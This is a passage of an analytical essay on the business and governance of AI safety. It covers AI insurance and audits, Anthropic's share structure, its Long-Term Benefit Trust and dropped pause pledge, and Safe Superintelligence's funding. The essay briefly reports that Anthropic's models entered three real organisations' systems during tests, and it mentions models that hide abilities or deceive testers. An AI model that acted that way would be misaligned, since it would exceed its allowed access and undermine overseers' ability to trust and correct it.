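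IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A company deciding whether to invest in audit software has to guess whether that will happen.

The US government also reviews some models itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had discussed a voluntary model evaluation framework with several developers but would not publish it. In June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before release.

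A government that can delay a release has far more influence than one that can impose a $1 million fine. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose about $42 million for each month its whole business was off the market. It would pay a testing firm $2 million to avoid a month's delay, provided it knew which tests the government would accept. If the criteria stay secret, outside firms cannot easily sell preparation for them, and free government testing may replace some of the work developers now pay for.

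### Insurance against AI failures

An insurer collects a premium from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* explains why it needs many customers, using the example of flood policies that each cost £100 and have a 10% chance of a £600 claim. An insurer with ten customers and no reserves has about a 26% chance of going bankrupt, because two claims would exceed the premiums it collected. With 100 customers, it would take 17 claims, and the chance falls to about 2%.

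The calculation assumes that one customer's flood doesn't make another's more likely. AI customers often rent the same model, so one faulty update could harm all of them at once. An insurer facing a 10% chance of 100 claims on the same day could owe £60,000 after collecting £10,000, and selling more policies would increase the potential loss. Insurers can limit what they pay on each policy, but then the customer or the public bears the rest. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, separate failures than to a catastrophe.

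The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), founded by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, tries to make those smaller failures insurable. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported its public launch. The company had raised $15 million in seed funding, about 20 times the size of Aligned AI's angel round. According to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company Raises $15 Million Seed Funding* (Chowdhry, 2025), the investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a fund run by Nat Friedman, who had also backed Conjecture.

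AIUC combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. The standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) compares it to SOC 2, a report on a supplier's security controls that business customers often ask to see. In the audit, testers put an AI agent through simulated attacks and mistakes. If the agent passes, existing insurers offer cover for some of its failures.

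The first policy covers ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, against financial losses from invented information and leaked data. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests modelled on real AI failures, in 14 risk categories. Insurers normally set prices using years of past claims, but few exist for AI agents, so they have to rely on these tests instead.

Suppose the tests show that an agent leaks personal data in one of every 10,000 conversations. If it holds a million conversations a year and each leak costs $500, the insurer should expect to pay $50,000 a year. A guardrail that prevented half the leaks would save the insurer $25,000, and the insurer could pass some of that on through a lower premium. The customer could then compare the saving with the guardrail's price.

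An insurer can also require safeguards as a condition of cover. In Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, Kvist says that the AIUC-1 certificate requires guardrails that would prevent real incidents, and that leading insurers trust it enough to cover those who earn it. Kvist sells the certificate, so his praise is weaker evidence than an insurer's willingness to risk its own money.

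How much better the tests become depends on who pays when they are wrong. If the real rate of leaks were 21 times the tested rate, an error as large as one in OpenAI's study of safety tests, the expected cost would rise from $50,000 to about $1 million. An insurer that bears this loss has a strong reason to demand better tests. AIUC has less reason if it earns fees for certificates while its partners pay the claims. It is unclear how AIUC and its partners divide the losses, how many policies AIUC has sold, what they cost and whether any customer has made a claim.

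Demand for separate AI cover also depends on what ordinary business insurance includes. If a company's general liability policy already pays for harm caused by its chatbot, the company has little reason to buy another. If the policy excludes AI losses, the company must buy special cover, prevent those losses or accept the risk. Exclusions could therefore help both AIUC and sellers of guardrails.

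### Testing the spending forecast

Eric estimated in his essay that "mid to high single digit percentages of overall AI spend" would go to risk and compliance. He based this on comparisons with finance and cybersecurity and expected the spending to grow quickly over the following decade.

Gartner's forecasts provide a rough check on Eric's range. They imply that customers will spend about 4% as much on securing AI as on models and platforms in 2026, which is just below the range. Gartner expects spending on securing AI to rise 69% to $4.8 billion in 2027. That would be at least 5% of spending on models and platforms if that spending stayed below about $96 billion.

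But overall AI spending also includes chips, data centres and the staff who build AI systems. If the total were five times what customers spend on models and platforms, the share would be less than 1%. Gartner's figure for securing AI leaves out some of what Eric probably had in mind, such as lawyers and compliance staff. His forecast looks plausible as a share of software spending but too high, so far, as a share of all AI spending. He gave it a decade, so it could still prove right.

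Even a correct forecast would be of limited comfort to an alignment company, because none of Gartner's named categories is for alignment.

### Does compliance pay for safety or paperwork?

Critics of compulsory audits can point out that Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, which gives developers a reason to promise little and to word their plans vaguely. A company with a demanding plan might fail an audit that a more dangerous competitor passes. Cooley says audit reports could also become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives developers another reason to prefer narrow reports.

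Financial auditing provides a partial answer. Auditors examine a company's records and controls, but do not certify that it is a good investment. Investors still find audits useful because companies must keep records that an outsider can check, and false statements become riskier. AI audits could do the same. If a developer claims to have tested a model for deception, an auditor could ask for the test, its date and the result. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the limits of auditing. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company.

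The Malackowskis prefer the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894, when faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings. A laboratory can overload a cable and see whether it catches fire, so its certificate describes how the product behaves. Insurers can also compare certified products with their own fire records.

In the Malackowskis' account, people first learn to measure a new technology's dangers, and a profession then grows around the measurements. Illinois, however, has ordered annual audits before anyone can measure alignment in this way. Auditors can begin with records, security and known failures, for which useful checks already exist. They could also pay researchers to develop better tests, but a developer that only needs a compliant report has little reason to choose an auditor that charges more to fund that research.

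## Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and the charge of mission drift

Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) have raised far more money than any other companies founded on safety, but their investors are not paying for a safety product. Aligned AI's angel investors bet that customers would buy alignment, whereas Anthropic's investors own part of a company that sells Claude, a family of AI models that people use to write software, search documents and answer questions. Safety is Anthropic's stated reason for existing, but customers who don't care about it can still find Claude useful. SSI has no known customers. Its founders promised to build only a safe superintelligence and asked investors to wait for it.

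Both companies therefore avoid the difficulty of selling alignment, but they are trying to build the technology that their founders consider dangerous. Critics accuse Anthropic in particular of mission drift, meaning that it is gradually replacing its founding purpose with what makes money.

### How Anthropic grew

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not developing AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In a 2023 essay on its core views, the company justified building models itself by arguing that some dangers appear only in very capable systems. If a small model cannot plan a convincing deception, researchers cannot use it to test a method for catching one. Leahy gave a similar reason for Conjecture to train its own models.

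This argument has no natural stopping point. Competitors keep improving their models, so a company that wants to study the most capable systems has to keep building more expensive ones and finding the money for them.

Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) traces the growth of Anthropic's funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in May 2021. In April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 people and wanted to study increasingly powerful models, it raised another $580 million, mostly from FTX. It released Claude in March 2023, and Amazon then committed up to $8 billion in two stages. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026.

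Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter was almost $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Ignoring dilution, an investment made at the March 2025 valuation would have grown about 24-fold in 20 months. No company that sells alignment has offered investors a comparable return.

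According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, the company would bring in $67.8 billion over four quarters.

Anthropic can easily pay next year's bills. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private sale added roughly $105 billion. But this covers only about a quarter of its purchase commitments, so the company must keep growing or raising money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before its US listing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. Its financial pressure comes much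 more from those commitments than from past losses.

### What public benefit status does

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that its directors may consider this purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, as well as shareholders' returns.

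In an online discussion of safety startups, one commenter advised every company with a purpose to be a public benefit corporation from the beginning, having seen several fail because their founders' goals conflicted with their duties to investors. Public benefit status prevents part of that conflict because the law allows directors to give up profit for the company's stated purpose.

The public benefit corporation form allows directors to give up profit for the public benefit, but does much less to make them do so. When Anthropic explained why it wanted a further safeguard, it acknowledged that the form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the different interests, so someone harmed by Claude could not sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million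 worth.

The purpose is also broad. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 founding document used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that a later version introduced the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors could cite either wording to justify releasing or withholding a powerful model that might help cure diseases but might also help someone cause one.

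### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Another of Anthropic's safeguards is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust holds one of five types of share, and only one type was for sale in the listing.

| Share | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
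|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public and other ordinary investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| Class F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters | No |
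| Class N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but their single Class F share lets them outvote all other shareholders on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three by itself and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. HeadTopics expects the founders to control this committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president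 and a co-founder, sits on it.

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the founders disagree. The trustees cannot stop the release themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either. But they alone choose three of the seven directors, and they can replace those three with people who share their concern. The new directors would then need one more vote. If the seventh director agrees with them, the board can delay the model or appoint a new chief executive. Otherwise, the model goes on sale. The trust therefore has real influence, but where it matters most, that influence may depend on a director whom the founders had to approve.

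Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees may care about safety as much as the trustees do, and many joined Anthropic for that reason. But the listing has made thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper, and a long delay could reduce the value of their shares. Armstrong drew a similar lesson from the weakness of OpenAI's board.

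The balance will change when the founders leave. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

He doubts, however, that it is suited to judging AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They can recognise a badly run company, but they would have to rely on specialists to decide whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of the people who know the model best work for Anthropic.

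### Safe Superintelligence and the promise to wait

SSI tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had also invested in Conjecture. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quotes the company's promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders said this plan would protect their work from short-term commercial demands.

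SSI has no revenue and depends entirely on its investors. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, announced a further investment in July 2026, but the companies did not disclose the amount. Singh cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion from Nvidia and $8 billion in all, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a total of $7 billion. SSI has just over 50 employees, so even the lower total is more than $100 million per employee.

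Investors in Safe Superintelligence have been willing to fund years of research without a customer, which investors hardly ever did for small alignment companies. This is partly because of Sutskever's reputation and partly because of the potential return. A working superintelligence could be worth more than any existing company, so an investor might accept a small chance of success, while a method that makes other companies' models safer offers no comparable return.

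Outsiders know almost nothing about what the money has produced. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported in August 2026 that SSI had published no research in two years and that its website held little more than a mission statement and job advertisements. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to the secret work. Nvidia's interest suggests the work is technically promising, but Nvidia also sells the computers SSI will use, and it did not need to establish that the result would be safe.

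Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever became chief executive. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something before superintelligence after all. He said that progress could take longer than expected and that it might be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. In August 2026, Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company planned to launch its first model that month. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. SSI appears to have made no public release by December 2026.

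The rumours concern a model that keeps learning after its release by updating its weights as it reads. If they are true, the model would be harder to test than current ones, because it could pass a developer's tests, keep changing and behave differently a month later. Globes notes that experts are unsure whether SSI has made AI safer.

An early release could still be good for safety, because outsiders would at last have something to examine. But it would break the plain meaning of the promise SSI used to raise its first funding, and that promise was the company's main protection against commercial pressure.

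### How a mission drifts

According to the usual explanation, a company's mission can drift even if no one abandons their principles. Suppose a developer has finished a new model and its safety team asks for another month of testing. The sales department can estimate the revenue that the delay would lose. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month, so if a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a month's delay would lose about $570 million.

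The safety team has no comparable figure. It may believe that the tests have a 1% chance of finding a serious fault, but it cannot show how it reached that number. If the tests find nothing, the delay looks like a waste, and if the company skips them and nothing happens, skipping them looks wise even if the company was lucky. Managers see the delay every time but rarely see what caution prevented, so close decisions tend to favour the release.

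A single decision of this kind may be sensible. But if a company gives up 5% of its remaining safety effort in each of 20 close decisions, it keeps 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of what it started with, a cut that nobody would have proposed all at once.

A company's early decisions also affect who makes its later ones. The Apollo Research commenter who described how testers could drift towards ordinary customers said in the same online discussion that a company might build a product only to pay for safety research, then move its best people to it because the company needs sales to survive. Some investors join because of the product, and some new employees mainly want to ship it. The commenter thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, and advised founders to make sure that what earned money also increased safety.

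Another participant replied that all these objections amount to saying people could do better alignment work if they didn't have to worry about profit. That is true, but it only helps people who can get funding elsewhere.

In a later discussion, a more hostile commenter wrote that safety companies almost always end up making things worse. A supporter of such companies replied that he knew of too few cases to call this a pattern. He accepted that Anthropic was the strongest example, since it began as a safety company and now clearly advances the most capable AI, but added that nonprofits have harmful incentives too. Conjecture doesn't support the critics' claim, because it gave up building AI and its chief executive now campaigns for a ban.

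Anthropic's voting structure prevents disappointed shareholders from replacing its founders, but it doesn't reduce the pressure from suppliers who expect payment, employees paid partly in shares, or customers who can switch to a rival's better model. Everyone at Anthropic can now also follow its commercial success daily through the share price, while nobody publishes a comparable measure of safety.

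International Business Times reports that Anthropic warned investors of a possible AI catastrophe so costly that no insurance would cover it. Shareholders could lose only what they had invested, even in that case, so the share price reflects little of the worst risk.

### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. In it, the company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. This directly addressed the drift argument, because by deciding in advance when to stop, Anthropic would avoid weighing a known loss of revenue against an uncertain danger when a valuable model was ready.

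In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck and neck ever since Claude's launch. If so, Anthropic would seldom have such a lead, and the new policy would seldom require it to pause. Anthropic now promises to publish its safety plans and reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can check these documents, but publishing them does not by itself delay development.

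Anthropic's defenders can argue that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful company, so the original pledge was a mistake and withdrawing it was a correction rather than drift. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. It withdrew the pledge in the same month that it raised $30 billion. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, but it is what critics who allege drift would expect, which is that a company keeps a commitment until doing so might hurt its business.

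Other decisions in 2026 were more cautious. In April, Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because of its cybersecurity capabilities. At the end of August, it announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

The August pause is weak evidence about the mission. It came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests, and almost any company would stop after that, if only to avoid being sued. Restricting Mythos Preview is better evidence because Anthropic did it before any known harm and gave up potential sales. But the limited release also impressed customers with the model's power and protected the company from blame.

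Anthropic's dispute with the US government had a clearer cost. Financial Express reports that the government moved to restrict the company's public business after Anthropic opposed mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In August a court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic accepted a measurable financial loss for a principle, which a simple version of the drift argument would not predict. But the principle concerns how customers use AI, and a company could keep to it while taking more risks with how its models behave.

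In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to host outside evaluators, developers to coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its competitors did, but Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

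He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, and that its business will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company can't easily ask its industry to slow down while telling investors that its own business depends on speeding up. Both positions can be sincere, because a company may want everyone to slow down and still compete as hard as it can until they do. But investors have put in over $100 billion on the assumption that the competition will continue.

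Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. According to NDTV Profit, the filing does contain a warning that the public benefit purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to complain later if the company slows down, but it doesn't make slowing down more likely.

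### Does Anthropic make the race safer or faster?

A company that had drifted far from its mission could still be good for safety overall if the alternative was worse. Anthropic's defenders point to its research, including the 2023 work on sparse autoencoders that followed Conjecture's early experiments. They also credit Anthropic with influencing competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy within about nine months of that policy's release, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to accept outside evaluators. Legislators also listen more readily to a leading developer than to a small institute, and Anthropic supported the Illinois law on independent audits.

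But if competitors wrote safety policies because Anthropic had one, they have less reason to keep a promise to pause now that Anthropic has dropped its own.

Critics reply that every strong competitor makes the others hurry. They fear that a successful safety company also draws investment, talented engineers and customers into AI that might otherwise have stayed away. One commenter in the discussion of safety startups went further and argued that unreliability slows AI development, so research that makes AI more reliable lets developers move faster at the same level of risk. Another disagreed, arguing that money and national rivalry drive the race and would still do so without any alignment research.

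Anthropic's defenders and critics can both cite the history of Claude's launch. Anthropic says it had trained a first version by spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began without Anthropic. Defenders conclude that holding Claude back only affected which company released a chatbot first. Critics argue that Anthropic was able to wait, but stopped waiting once a rival had shown how much money there was to make.

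The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let m be the number of months by which Anthropic brings forward dangerous AI, v the reduction in the risk of catastrophe from each extra month of preparation, and g the reduction that Anthropic achieves through its research and influence. The company makes the world safer if

g > m × v

Suppose Anthropic lowers the risk by one percentage point but brings the danger forward by six months. If each month of preparation lowers the risk by 0.1 points, losing six months adds 0.6 points, and the company does more good than harm. At 0.2 points a month, the loss adds 1.2 points, and the company does more harm than good. These numbers are invented. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones, so people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether it should exist.

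Some evidence could narrow the disagreement. If OpenAI and Google regularly brought releases forward in response to Claude, m would be larger than defenders assume. If they adopted Anthropic's safety methods and could show they had not been developing similar ones, g would be larger than critics assume. Internal planning documents would settle both questions better than release dates, and a court case or official inquiry might make some of them public.

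The charge of drift is easier to test because it concerns one company's choices. Anthropic could publish the share of its computing that it spends on safety research each year and let an auditor check it. That share could fall even as safety research grew. If Anthropic's total computing grew 14-fold while safety's share fell from 20% to 5%, safety research would use 3.5 times as much computing as before, but capabilities work would have grown much faster. Defenders would cite the increase in safety research, while critics would cite its smaller share. The share is the better test of drift because it shows how the company chose to use its new resources.

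The strongest evidence against the charge of mission drift would be a finished model that Anthropic held back for a stated safety reason while a competitor sold something similar, with an estimate of what the delay had cost. A vote in which the trust's directors overruled the founders, and the decision stood, would also be strong evidence. Neither is publicly known to have happened. That could mean the safeguards are weak, or that the founders and trustees have not yet disagreed over anything that serious.
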